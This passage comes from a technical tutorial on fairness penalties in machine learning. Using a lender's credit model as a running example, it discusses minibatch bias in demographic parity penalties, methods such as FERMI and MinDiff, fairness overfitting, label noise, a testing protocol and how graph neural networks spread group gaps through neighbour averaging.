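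Predicted probabilities vary less than decisions, because applicants who score 0.45 and 0.55 differ by only 0.10, while their decisions differ by 1 if one is approved and the other rejected. The last column below assumes a standard deviation of 0.2 for scores within each group, compared with 0.5 for decisions.

| Batch | From B | From A | Average absolute decision gap | Average absolute score gap |
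|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, random | 10 | 22 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 32, balanced | 16 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 512, random | 154 | 358 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 512, group B only 1% of applicants | 5 | 507 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

A sharpened sigmoid loses part of this advantage because its values lie close to 0 and 1 and so vary almost as much as decisions do.

### Why the noise pushes predictions together

With a signed gap, the errors would cancel over many batches. The absolute value and the square prevent this, because batch gaps of −0.15 and +0.15 both count as 0.15. For the squared score gap, the average over batches is:

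average batch penalty = (true gap)² + variance of scores in A / number from A + variance of scores in B / number from B

Training minimises all three terms. At a fixed batch size, it can reduce the last two only by making the scores within each group more alike, which does not improve parity.

The size of this effect follows from the simple case used earlier for λ, with squared error as the prediction loss and a model that can treat the groups separately. Shrinking a group's scores towards their average costs accuracy but reduces the noise term, and the two balance at:

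share of the spread that remains = 1 / (1 + λ / (group's share of the batch × its members in the batch))

| | Group A, λ = 1 | Group B, λ = 1 | Group A, λ = 10 | Group B, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 32 | 94% | 76% | 60% | 24% |
| Batch of 512 | 99.6% | 98% | 96% | 82% |

The smaller group's scores lose the most spread. With λ at 10 and batches of 32, group B's scores keep only a quarter of their spread, so the lender can hardly tell good applicants in that group from bad ones. A weight of 10 is plausible, since a squared penalty needed it in the earlier example to reduce a score gap of 0.20 to 0.004.

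The absolute value has a similar bias near parity. It also sometimes pushes the groups' scores further apart, because the gap in a small batch can have the opposite sign to the true gap. If the true score gap is 0.05, this happens in about a quarter of batches of 32.

### Correcting the estimate

The simplest remedy is a larger batch, if memory allows. Adding up the gradients from 16 batches of 32 does not replace one batch of 512, because the sum keeps the bias from each small batch. *MIFair* (2026), which uses a mutual-information penalty, warns that batches must be large and include every subgroup. A group that makes up 1% of applicants is absent from 72% of random batches of 32.

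Stratified batches fix the number of people from each group. For the lender, equal group sizes reduce the noise only slightly, from 0.15 to 0.14. If group B makes up 1% of applicants, a balanced batch of 512 cuts the average decision gap from 0.19 to about 0.04. But balancing gives group B more influence on the prediction loss, unless the lender reweights the records or draws a separate batch for the penalty.

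Keeping the group proportions constant across batches also ensures that if every batch has a score gap of zero, the batches combined do too. This can fail when the proportions vary. Suppose one batch has eight people from A and two from B, all scoring 0.8, and the next has two from A and eight from B, all scoring 0.2. Each batch has a gap of zero, but over both batches group A averages 0.68 and group B 0.32. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* enforces parity batch by batch, so its guarantee adds a correction for varying group proportions to the gap it permits within a batch.

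To reuse earlier batches, the lender can keep a running average of each group's score, updated as 0.9 times the old average plus 0.1 times the new batch's average. If the model didn't change, this would reduce the noise as much as a batch 19 times as large. The gradient of a squared gap is twice the gap times the gradient of the gap, so the program can take the gap from the running averages and its gradient from the current batch. If it updates the averages only after the step, the errors in the two are nearly independent and most of the bias disappears. But the averages include scores from earlier versions of the model, which matters most early in training.

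Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, remove the bias by rewriting the penalty. Their method, FERMI, penalises a relative of mutual information. With two groups and yes/no decisions, it is the squared gap multiplied by p(1 − p) and divided by q(1 − q), where p is group A's share and q is the overall selection rate. For the lender it equals 0.034. The rewriting relies on an identity that is easiest to see for a plain square:

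x² = the largest value of 2wx − w², over all numbers w

If x is 0.20, then w = 0.10 gives 0.03 and w = 0.20 gives the maximum, 0.04. For any fixed w, x is only multiplied by a constant, so a batch average estimates the expression without bias. Training alternates between adjusting the model's parameters to lower the loss and adjusting w to raise it. Since the maximum occurs when w equals x, w works much like a running average of the gap. FERMI computes the group shares once, from the full dataset, so each applicant contributes a separate term and a batch need not include every group.

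Lowy and colleagues prove that this method converges for any batch size, even one applicant, to a point where the gradient of the full loss is close to zero. That point may not be the best model, and a larger λ requires more steps. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) adds that the ordinary approach, which computes the penalty from scratch on each batch, lacks this guarantee and may produce unfair models.

In a test on Adult with logistic regression and batches of 1 to 64, FERMI had the best trade-off curve at every batch size, and with batches of 4 it nearly matched training on the full dataset. With batches of 1, none of its three competitors beat a crude baseline that randomly replaces some predictions with "low income". *f-FERM* (Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn, 2023) extends the method to a family of divergences. With four groups defined by gender and race, the extended method performed well on batches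 from 2 records up to the full dataset, while competing methods deteriorated on the smaller batches. The two papers share two authors, so an independent replication would be useful.

Outside this extreme range, batch size may matter less. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tried batches of 32 to 1,024 on seven datasets and found small, inconsistent effects on fairness. On two sets of skin images, the parity gap grew with batch size. The benchmark covers bias mitigation in general, so it is weak evidence about a large λ on a squared gap. A lender with two sizeable groups can probably start with batches of several hundred and an ordinary penalty. FERMI makes more sense when there are many small groups or when memory can hold only a few records at a time.

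### When parity in training does not carry over

Even an exact penalty measures the gap only on the training records. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) study how much the gap grows on new data. They trained neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records, without a penalty and with each of three penalties: the score gap, HSIC and the prejudice remover. For each training size n, they drew 2n records 21 times and split each draw into training and test halves in 50 different ways, which gave 1,050 models.

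All four methods had larger gaps on test data than in training, especially when there were few records. Compared with no penalty, some penalties slightly reduced this increase from training to test, while others enlarged it, in some cases doubling it. The table gives the remaining gap between men and women on test data. In the balanced rows, every training batch was half men and half women.

| Penalty | 250 training records | 1,000 | 2,500 |
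|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap, ordinary batches | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| Score gap, balanced batches | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| HSIC, ordinary batches | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| HSIC, balanced batches | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.008 |

Some of the gap at 250 records is noise in the test half. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, a model with no gap in the population would still show a gap of about 0.02 on 175 people from one group and 75 from the other.

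Laakom and colleagues say that balancing helps by an order of magnitude. That holds for these two penalties with 2,500 records, but not with 250. The prejudice remover's gap stayed above 0.10 at every size, and the score-gap penalty's gap for gender on the Adult dataset fell only from 0.038 to 0.020.

It is also doubtful that balancing works mainly by reducing overfitting. Overfitting shrinks as data grow, but the benefit of balancing here gets larger. HSIC's gap on ordinary batches hardly changes between 250 and 2,500 records, which suggests that the penalty was too weak and that balancing strengthened it. A test gap of 0.003 on 2,500 people is smaller than chance would produce if scores were well spread, so the balanced model's scores probably lie close together. Anyone who copies the method should check accuracy and the spread of scores as well as the gap.

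The theory behind the experiment gives an upper limit on the expected growth. In its simplest form, for a training set of n records with n_A and n_B people in the two groups:

expected growth of the gap ≤ √(n × I / 2) × [1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2)]

I is the mutual information between the trained model and the features and group labels of its training records, so it is large for a model that has memorised them. It leaves out the outcome labels because parity does not depend on them. For the lender's 700 and 300 records, the limit is 0.106 × √I. With 500 in each group it would be 0.089 × √I, and with 990 and 10 it would be 1.89 × √I. A gap cannot exceed 1, so this last limit is useful only if I is small. If I stays the same, four times as many records roughly halve the limit.

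For a neural network, I is usually impossible to compute. Laakom and colleagues therefore derive tighter versions that use the difference in the measured gap between the two halves of the data, and these followed the actual growth closely. But estimating them takes many training runs, and they describe an average over those runs, so a lender with one model learns more from a held-out sample. The formula is also about how many people from each group are in the training set, so it supports collecting more data on group B more directly than balancing the batches.

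### Very large models

Earlier results for neural networks were worse. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 223,413 chest X-rays and compared how well they ranked sick patients above healthy ones within each sex. Without a penalty, the average difference between the sexes was 0.002 in training and 0.047 on test data. With a penalty on the ratio of the groups' average probabilities, a form of parity, the difference was 0.004 in training and 0.076 on test data.

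This is weak evidence about parity penalties, because the measure was ranking quality, which a parity penalty does not target, and the test set had only 234 images. On the much larger validation set, the difference was 0.007 without the penalty and 0.011 with it. Laakom and colleagues have since measured the parity gap itself and found that it grows on new data, but grows less when there are more records.

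Research on MinDiff, a penalty in the TensorFlow machine-learning library, has since explained why some fairness penalties stop working in large networks. MinDiff is meant to equalise false negative rates, and it uses the MMD to compare the groups' scores among people whose true label is positive. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) used it to train networks to predict blond hair in CelebA photographs. Only 6% of the blond people in CelebA are men, and networks miss blond men far more often than blond women.

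The researchers varied the network's width, the number of channels in its first block. At widths of about 11 or more, the network could fit its training data perfectly. The table gives averages over ten runs with 95% intervals.

| Width | Gap in false negative rates, no penalty | With MinDiff, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 ± 1.4 points | 37.1 ± 5.9 points |
| 64 | 42.5 ± 2.0 points | 41.6 ± 2.7 points |

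The wide network reached zero training error after about 20,000 of its 48,000 steps. With no errors left in either group, MinDiff had no difference in errors to penalise. The network still made errors on test photographs, and the gap between blond men and blond women stayed at about 42 points.

Keeping the network from fitting perfectly, either by stopping training early or by flooding, restored some of the benefit. Flooding reverses the gradient of the prediction loss when that loss falls below a chosen floor. Veldanda and colleagues then gave each sex its own threshold to hold the gap to 10 points. The widest network's test error was 5.8% without MinDiff, 6.1% with it, and 4.7% with MinDiff and either method. Their comparison on CelebA has no network with early stopping or flooding alone, so it is unclear how much MinDiff contributed. On a dataset of bird photographs, flooding helped only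 a little.

Veldanda and colleagues point out that this failure does not apply to demographic parity. If two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, a network that fits its training data perfectly still has a gap of 20 percentage points. A squared penalty is then 0.04, and it still has a gradient unless the scores are completely saturated at 0 and 1.

A large network can also close the training gap by memorising individual applicants, raising the scores of some in group B and lowering those of some in group A. The gap can then reopen on new applicants, whom the network has not memorised. Early stopping may help here too, but the MinDiff experiments did not test this.

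### When the applicants change

A held-out sample from the same period cannot reveal a later change in who applies. Suppose the lender approves 60% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, whatever their group, and 60% of each group is salaried. Both selection rates are 44%. If a new advertising campaign brings in more self-employed people from group B, so that only 30% of its applicants are salaried, group B's selection rate falls to 32% and the decision gap grows from zero to 12 points, even though the model has not changed.

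Other changes do not affect parity. If group B doubles in size but its mix of applicants stays the same, its selection rate does not change. If a recession makes everyone less likely to repay while their recorded features stay the same, the model becomes less accurate but its decisions do not change. The lender can therefore monitor parity as soon as applications arrive, whereas monitoring equalised odds would require waiting years for repayments.

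Baharlouei and colleagues measured this problem with a newer version of the Adult census data. They trained models on data from one state, California or Texas, to a parity violation of 0.02, then tested them in all 50 states. Two methods designed for changes in population stayed closer to that level than ordinary fairness methods did. Both penalise the worst violation among populations within a chosen distance δ of the training data. One adds a term for how quickly the violation would grow if the population changed slightly, and was more accurate. The other, designed for larger changes, stayed closer to the original level of parity.

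Either method protects only against changes of about the size the lender chose for δ, and the lender cannot know in advance how large the actual change will be. If the lender already has data from several regions or years, it can test the model on each one separately before giving up some accuracy for this protection.

### Wrong or missing group labels

Computing a parity penalty requires each applicant's group, at least during training. If clerical errors flip 10% of the group labels at random, the lender's recorded group A contains 630 people from A and 30 from B, and its recorded group B contains 270 from B and 70 from A. The measured selection rates become 49% and 34%, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 15. With 20% of labels flipped, it shrinks to 11. A measured gap of zero still means a true gap of zero, because random errors only shrink the gap. But the penalty is weaker than λ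 implies, and any remaining gap is larger than measured.

Experiments show the same weakening. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) added increasing noise to a model's estimates of group membership while requiring exact parity. The true gap rose steadily towards what it was with no fairness requirement, but prediction error stayed about the same, so a lender that tracked only accuracy would miss the growing gap. Baharlouei and colleagues flipped between 1% and 20% of the gender labels in Adult and compared methods at 80% accuracy. Their two robust methods had lower parity violations on test data than the alternatives.

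Many lenders do not record race and have to estimate it, for example from where applicants live. Those errors aren't random, and they can make the gap look larger. Take these 1,000 applicants:

| | In mostly-A areas | In mostly-B areas |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 650 people, 340 approved | 50 people, 10 approved |
| Group B | 100 people, 50 approved | 200 people, 40 approved |

The true selection rates are 50% and 30%, a gap of 20 points. A lender that assigns everyone the majority group of their area finds 52% and 20%, a gap of 32 points. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) proves that this kind of estimate, as used in lending, can be too high or too low, depending on how approval varies with location within each group. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) proposes a bound on the error of estimates that weight people by their group probabilities, so that a lender can report a range for the gap.

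Labels missing at random do less harm than wrong ones. Lowy and colleagues deleted 90% of the gender labels in Adult and computed the penalty from the roughly 3,000 records that still had one, while the prediction loss used all the records. FERMI's trade-off curve was only slightly worse than with every label, but competing methods barely beat the crude baseline. Applicants who volunteer their group are not a random sample, so the lender cannot count on this result when disclosure is voluntary. It could ask a random sample of applicants for their group and compare selection rates in that sample with those among the volunteers.

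### A test protocol

1. **Set data aside before training.** The lender should test on applicants it has used neither to fit the model nor to choose λ or the threshold. If one person applied several times, all those applications belong on the same side of the split. It is best to hold out the most recent months, which also gives an early sign of a change in applicants.

2. **Compute one gap over the whole test set.** Training programs often log the average of the absolute gaps in each batch. With batches of 32, that average is about 0.15 for decisions even when the true gap is zero.

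3. **Give an interval, with the number of people in each group.** Suppose the lender tests 700 people from A and 300 from B and approves 44% and 40%. The standard error of the 4-point gap is √(0.44 × 0.56/700 + 0.40 × 0.60/300), or 3.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 11 points. It includes zero, but it also includes a gap of 10 points. To claim that the gap is below 5 points, the lender needs an interval that lies entirely between −5 and 5. An interval of plus or minus 2 points takes about 11,300 applicants at these group shares. For small samples, where the usual formula is unreliable, *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) derives more cautious intervals from Bernstein's inequality. If people appear more than once, the lender can resample whole people to estimate the uncertainty, as *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* does with patients who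 have several images.

4. **Correct for noise when there are many groups.** With 24 groups of 50 people and a true selection rate of 44% in all of them, the highest and lowest rates in the sample typically differ by about 27 points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the common summaries of such differences are too high on average. They recommend the variance of the rates between groups, minus the part due to sampling. Ordinary bootstrapping, which resamples the test data to get an interval, adds a second layer of noise, so their method subtracts that as well. On Adult, uncorrected measures indicated significant differences in performance between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

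5. **Train with several seeds.** Five or ten runs show how much the gap varies by chance in training. Averaging over seeds doesn't narrow the interval from step 3, because every model meets the same test applicants. The lender should also report the gap of the particular model it will use, since an average of 3 points can include a model with 8.

6. **Compare the training gap with the test gap.** If both are large, the penalty is too weak or its surrogate is a poor match for the decisions. If only the test gap is large, and by more than its interval explains, more data on the smaller group or an earlier stop is likelier to help than a larger λ.

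7. **Repeat the measurement on live applicants.** The lender can do this every month with the threshold it actually uses, and should decide beforehand how large a gap will trigger retraining.

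## Where a penalty falls short in graph models

So far, the lender's model has scored each applicant from that applicant's own data. A graph neural network also uses data about people linked to the applicant. Each person is a node in a graph, and an edge between two people can represent a friendship, a money transfer or just a similarity. *Towards Fair Graph Prompting* (Yang, Fu and Li, 2025) uses one credit dataset in which edges join customers with similar credit behaviour.

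Most people in such graphs link mainly to their own group, so the average the network computes for each person comes mostly from one group's data. Some researchers argue that a parity penalty cannot fully make up for this. The mechanism they describe is real, but the experiments only partly support their conclusion.

### How neighbours' data enters a prediction

In the simplest kind of graph neural network, each layer averages and then transforms. Cong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *FairSample*, write a layer as:

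new data for a person = activation(average over the person and all neighbours × W)

W is a table of parameters that training adjusts, and the activation is a fixed nonlinear function. Suppose an applicant earns 30,000 a year and has three neighbours who earn 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. The first layer replaces the applicant's income with the average of all four incomes, 45,000, before applying W. A second layer averages the results again, which adds information from people two steps away. A final step turns the last layer's output into a probability.

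A parity penalty changes W but not who the neighbours are or how much each one counts, so this applicant's income still enters the model as 45,000 after any number of training steps. Cong and colleagues conclude that a penalty on the parameters alone may not be enough to make such a network both accurate and fair.

How rigid the averaging is varies between networks. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour, so the penalty's gradient also affects the averaging. GraphSAGE, another common design, can combine a person's own data with the neighbourhood average, as *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) describes. If the two have separate parameters, training can reduce the neighbours' influence.

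### How mixing changes the gap in averages

Cong and colleagues analyse a linear network, which has no activation functions, so its layers reduce to one weighted average over people followed by one matrix of parameters. In person i's average, the weight of person j is the probability that a random walk from i ends at j. The walk takes one step per layer, and each step either moves to a randomly chosen neighbour or stays put.

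Let β[a,a] be the average chance that a walk from group a ends in group a, and β[other,a] the chance that a walk from outside the group ends there. Let μ(a) and μ(other) be the average features of the two sets of people. If the walks end at typical members of each group, the averages after mixing are:

group a: β[a,a] × μ(a) + (1 − β[a,a]) × μ(other)

others: β[other,a] × μ(a) + (1 − β[other,a]) × μ(other)

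Subtracting the second from the first gives:

gap after mixing = (β[a,a] − β[other,a]) × (μ(a) − μ(other))

Walks may instead end at unusual people, for instance if the richest members of a group have the most links. Let δ be the largest distance between any person's value on a feature and their group's average. Each group's mixed average can then be off by at most δ per feature, so the difference between two groups can be off by 2δ. With d features, this adds up to at most 2√d × δ. The parameters can stretch the result by at most ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector:

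gap in raw scores ≤ ‖W‖ × ( |β[a,a] − β[other,a]| × distance between μ(a) and μ(other) + 2√d × δ )

The full theorem sums such terms over all groups. In the theorem, a gap can come from the features, the graph or the parameters, but a penalty acts directly only on the parameters.

For the lender, suppose each of the 700 applicants in group A and 300 in group B has 20 neighbours, and 95% of group A's links stay within group A. The other 5% are 700 links to group B, which make up 11.7% of group B's 6,000 links. The chance that one step to a neighbour ends in group A is then 0.95 from group A (β[A,A]) and 0.117 from group B (β[B,A]), so mixing leaves 83% of the gap in feature averages. If people formed links without regard to group, both chances would be 0.70 and the gap would vanish.

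The two chances never differ by more than 1, so mixing cannot widen the gap in averages, apart from the correction for unusual people. Mixing can still make decisions less equal, but explaining how requires looking at the spread of the data as well.

### Averages move closer while decisions move apart

In a simple example, two equally large groups are scored on one feature, which averages 1 in group A and 0 in group B, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. A lender that approves everyone above the midpoint, 0.5, approves about 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

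Now suppose the model replaces each person's value with the average value of 20 independent neighbours, each with a 95% chance of belonging to the person's own group. The group averages become 0.95 and 0.05, so the gap narrows to 0.90. The standard deviation falls much further, to 0.45, because individual differences largely cancel across 20 people. The midpoint is then one standard deviation from each group's average, so the lender approves 84% of group A and 16% of group B.

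| | Gap in averages | Standard deviation | Decision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before averaging | 1.00 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 95% of neighbours from own group | 0.90 | 0.45 | 68 points |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 42 points |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 17 points |
| 50% | 0 | 0.46 | 0 points |

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, prove a general version for normally distributed features with the same spread in both groups. Averaging makes the features more revealing of group membership, by their measure, if:

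(share of the gap in averages that remains)² × number of people averaged > 1

In the example this is 0.9² × 20, or 16.2. With 20 neighbours, the turning point comes when about 61% of them belong to a person's own group. In simulated graphs of 10,000 people, the parity gap generally grew more when more edges joined people of the same group, when the graph was denser, and when the groups were closer in size.

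*A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) separates the same two effects for the classes a network has to predict. Mixing makes different classes more alike, which hurts accuracy, while denoising makes members of the same class more alike, which helps. With sensitive groups, denoising is the problem, and it can also expose differences too small to notice in the original data. If the two averages in the example were only 0.1 apart, the decision gap would be 2 points before averaging and 8 points after. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a similar case, in which evenly spread features separate by group once they pass along edges that mostly connect members of the same group.

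Averaging creates two difficulties for a penalty. First, a surrogate such as the score gap may not track the decisions. If a linear model keeps the same parameters, averaging lowers its score gap by 10% but more than triples its decision gap, so a penalty on the score gap falls even as the decisions become less equal. Second, less information remains once the model ignores group differences, because averaging raises their share of the feature's variance from 6% to 50%.

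Real neighbours are rarely independent, which weakens the effect. If any two neighbours' deviations from their group averages had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation would fall only to 0.98 and the decision gap would be 35 points instead of 68. In theory, more layers would strengthen the effect. With independent features and few shared neighbours, a second round of averaging would push the gap above 99 points. But Cong and colleagues found that deeper models had smaller gaps on Pokec-z, one of their social networks, when they used their own method, which combines a penalty with changes to the graph.

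### Graph models trained with a penalty

Cong and colleagues tested penalised networks on six datasets. Four come from Pokec, a Slovak social network, where the model predicts which users are students. These are two samples of about 67,000 users, Pokec-n and Pokec-z, each used once with region and once with gender as the sensitive attribute. The fifth covers 403 NBA players linked on Twitter. The model predicts whether a player earns more than the median, and the groups are US and overseas players. The sixth is a LinkedIn network, for which the paper gives results only relative to its own method.

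The researchers drew five random splits of each dataset and, on the larger datasets, trained on only 500 labelled people. The penalty was the absolute gap between groups' average predicted probabilities, with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. For each method, they kept the settings whose validation accuracy was at least 95% of the best any method achieved, then chose the one with the smallest validation gap. If none of a method's settings met that threshold, they used its most accurate one.

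The version of GraphSAGE they used averages a random sample of each person's neighbours. PASS learns which neighbours to sample to make predictions more accurate. The table gives the gap on test data in percentage points, with standard deviations over the five splits.

| Data and sensitive attribute | Same-group edges | GraphSAGE, no penalty | GraphSAGE, penalty | PASS, no penalty | PASS, penalty |
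|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z, region | 96% | 6.6 ± 2.1 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 6.2 ± 1.4 | 1.5 ± 0.9 |
| Pokec-n, region | 95% | 1.9 ± 0.9 | 1.1 ± 0.5 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 1.1 ± 0.6 |
| Pokec-z, gender | 46% | 2.4 ± 2.1 | 1.7 ± 1.0 | 1.8 ± 1.6 | 2.2 ± 1.3 |
| Pokec-n, gender | 47% | 11.1 ± 2.3 | 7.5 ± 3.0 | 10.7 ± 1.8 | 10.7 ± 1.8 |
| NBA, nationality | 73% | 5.3 ± 4.5 | 7.7 ± 5.6 | 6.5 ± 6.6 | 6.5 ± 6.6 |

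The penalty worked best on the most segregated graph, Pokec-z by region, where it removed about two thirds of GraphSAGE's gap and three quarters of PASS's, and accuracy changed by less than one point. On Pokec-n by gender, GraphSAGE's gap fell from 11.1 points to 7.5. That reduction is a little over twice its standard error, so the penalty probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

PASS's gap is 10.7 with and without the penalty, and its accuracy and both standard deviations are also identical. This suggests that the selection rule picked λ = 0, which would make the "penalised" model the same as the unpenalised one. Larger weights may have reduced accuracy too much or failed to narrow the validation gap. Either would count against the penalty, but neither would show that a nonzero penalty left the gap at 10.7. PASS's two identical NBA results probably have the same explanation.

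GraphSAGE's increase from 5.3 to 7.7 on the NBA data means little because the test set holds at most 101 players. Even if it contained 50 from each group and every player had a 50% chance of being selected, chance alone would produce an average decision gap of about 8 points.

Kose and Shen (2022) ran a separate test in *FairNorm* with a two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), which averages over all neighbours. They trained it on half of the people in each graph. One comparison method was a parity penalty that replaces the yes/no decision with a hyperbolic tangent, a rescaled sigmoid. Another penalised the absolute covariance between the sensitive attribute and the prediction.

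| Data and sensitive attribute | No penalty | Covariance | Hyperbolic tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z, region | 6.8 ± 1.8 | 5.3 ± 1.4 | 2.1 ± 2.0 |
| Pokec-n, region | 1.7 ± 1.6 | 2.1 ± 1.3 | 1.9 ± 1.4 |
| Recidivism, race | 8.9 ± 0.7 | 8.8 ± 1.1 | 8.7 ± 0.8 |

On Pokec-z the result is close to that of Cong and colleagues, and the bounded surrogate again does much better than the linear one. The penalised models also had an extra layer that rescales the data, but in one version this layer alone lowered the gap only to 5.6. On Pokec-n the gap was already small without the penalty.

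The hyperbolic tangent penalty was probably too weak to matter on the recidivism data, which describe defendants released on bail and link those with similar criminal records and demographics. The gap did not change, and accuracy was almost the same, at 95.2% with the penalty and 95.0% with the rescaling layer alone. Kose and Shen chose the penalty's weight by grid search, and a larger weight might have closed more of the gap but lowered accuracy somewhat.

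### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem of Cong and colleagues gives an upper bound on the gap, not a lower bound. A penalty can always reach parity by making the predictions constant, and when W is zero, the bound is also zero for any graph.

A linear network can also reach parity in less drastic ways, and these still work with a graph. Suppose training finds a combination of features that has the same average in both groups. If neighbours are typical members of their groups, mixing only multiplies the gap between the averages by β[a,a] − β[other,a], so a gap of zero stays zero. The parameters that equalise average scores without a graph therefore equalise them with one. The graph can change how accurate the model is at parity, but the theorem does not cover accuracy.

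The limit is also very loose. In the example with 20 neighbours, a population of 1,000 would almost certainly include someone more than 6 units from their group's average. The correction for unusual people would then exceed 12, while the graph term is 0.9, so perfectly balanced neighbourhoods would reduce the limit by only about 7%. In *FairProp*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) derive a tighter limit from the distance between group averages and the variation within each group.

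Cong and colleagues leave nonlinear networks to future work, although all the graph networks they train are nonlinear. Yang and colleagues cover them with a limit that builds up layer by layer:

gap after a layer ≤ factor × gap before it + remainder

The factor is the product of the activation's steepest slope, the size of the averaging matrix and the size of W. If the factor is above 1, the gap can grow but won't necessarily do so. A penalty that shrinks W also lowers the factor, so it can offset the averaging.

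### Same-group edges explain only part of the gap

In the table for GraphSAGE and PASS, the largest unpenalised gaps are on Pokec-n by gender, where only 47% of edges join people of the same gender. If links within groups were the main cause, the largest gaps should appear where those links are most common. If the groups were equally large and had similar numbers of links, β[a,a] − β[other,a] would be about −0.06 for one step to a neighbour, so mixing should almost erase any gap in average features. Pokec-z has nearly the same share of same-gender edges, 46%, but an unpenalised gap of only 2.4 points, so that share cannot explain the 11.1-point gap on Pokec-n.

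The share of same-group edges is an imperfect measure because it depends on group sizes. If one group made up 84% of people, 73% of randomly formed edges would fall within groups. The NBA figure of 73% therefore does not establish that players prefer their own group.

A better test is to remove the edges. Cong and colleagues also trained a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that uses only a person's own data, with the same penalty. On Pokec-z by region, it had a larger gap than penalised GraphSAGE (3.0 points against 2.1) and was less accurate, even though 96% of the edges there connect people in the same region. On Pokec-n by gender, it had a smaller gap (4.9 points against 7.5) but was also less accurate (63.8% against 67.0%). Some of GraphSAGE's larger gap on Pokec-n may therefore be a trade-off for its higher accuracy.

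Other results on Pokec-n by gender also count against a purely structural explanation. FairGNN leaves the graph unchanged and adjusts only the model's parameters, using adversarial training and a covariance penalty. Its GCN version reached a gap of 5.3 points at 66.6% accuracy. The full method of Cong and colleagues, which also changes the graph, reached 4.7 points at 67.2%, a difference well within the variation between splits. Without the penalty, their method left a gap of 10.0 points.

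Comparisons of models trained without a penalty give the structural explanation more support. Jiang, Han and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron and several graph networks on Pokec, with region as the sensitive attribute, and on the NBA data. SGC is a linear network of the kind the theorem covers.

| Model | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | NBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.5 ± 0.9 | 22.4 ± 1.9 |
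| GAT | 2.4 ± 0.6 | 3.7 ± 2.2 | 20.1 ± 16.2 |
| GCN | 3.3 ± 2.4 | 3.5 ± 0.5 | 23.7 ± 2.7 |
| SGC | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 2.2 ± 0.3 | 22.6 ± 3.9 |

On Pokec-z, SGC's gap is three times the perceptron's, as the 20-neighbour example would suggest. On Pokec-n, SGC's increase is within the noise, though the GCN's is larger. On the NBA data, almost the whole gap is present without any edges. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023), a later version of the paper, adds a network called JKNet, whose gap on Pokec-z was 1.3 points, slightly below the perceptron's. It also reports that a parity penalty gives very different trade-off curves on different graph networks. The way a network combines data therefore seems to affect the gap, but not always in the same direction.

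The graph can also create a gap that the share of same-group edges does not reveal. Suppose half of each group has a high income, and everyone's neighbours are half from group A and half from group B, but 70% of the neighbours of people in group A have high incomes, against 40% for group B. Averaging over neighbours then turns equal shares of 0.50 into 0.70 and 0.40, although β[a,a] − β[other,a] is zero. In the theorem, this gap falls under the correction for unusual people. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026), a study of models that predict new links, criticises research on structural bias for still centring on homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people. A pattern like the one in the income example could explain the gender gap on Pokec-n, but Cong and colleagues did not test for it.

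They also did not report an unpenalised perceptron for gender, so their results do not show how much of the 11.1 points comes from the features alone. A lender that wants to know whether its graph is the obstacle should train models with and without edges, each with and without the penalty. It should then sweep λ for the two penalised models and compare their decision gaps at equal accuracy. If the model with edges has the larger gap, the way it combines neighbours' data is worth changing. If the gaps match across the sweep, the lender will gain more from a better surrogate or a larger λ.

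## Changing how graph models combine data

When a graph model has a larger gap than the same model without edges, the lender can change how the model averages data, as well as using the penalty. The lender can pick different neighbours for each applicant, or keep the neighbours and correct the averages as they spread through the graph.

### Choosing whose data to average

FairSample, the method that Cong and colleagues built on their theorem, changes the graph and keeps the penalty. The theorem suggests that each person's average should draw equally on every group. In a graph where most people link to their own group, this takes several steps:

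1. A first graph network predicts labels for people whose labels are unknown, and the program keeps the predictions with a confidence above 0.8. Otherwise, only the 500 labelled people could get new edges.
2. For each person with a known or predicted label, the program looks up to two steps away for people with the same label in another group. It links the person to a few of them at random. Requiring the same label is meant to protect accuracy.
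3. A sampler picks up to 20 neighbours for each person, and the network averages only their data and the person's own.
4. Training lowers the prediction loss plus λ times the score gap, adjusting the network and the sampler together.

If edges mostly join people from different groups, as they do for gender on Pokec, the second step adds edges within groups instead.

The sampler's chance of picking a neighbour depends on how similar the neighbour is to the person and on 1 divided by the number of neighbours in that neighbour's group. Training sets the weight of each factor. Picking a neighbour is a yes/no event with no useful gradient, so the program uses a technique from reinforcement learning to estimate how changing the probability of each pick would affect the loss.

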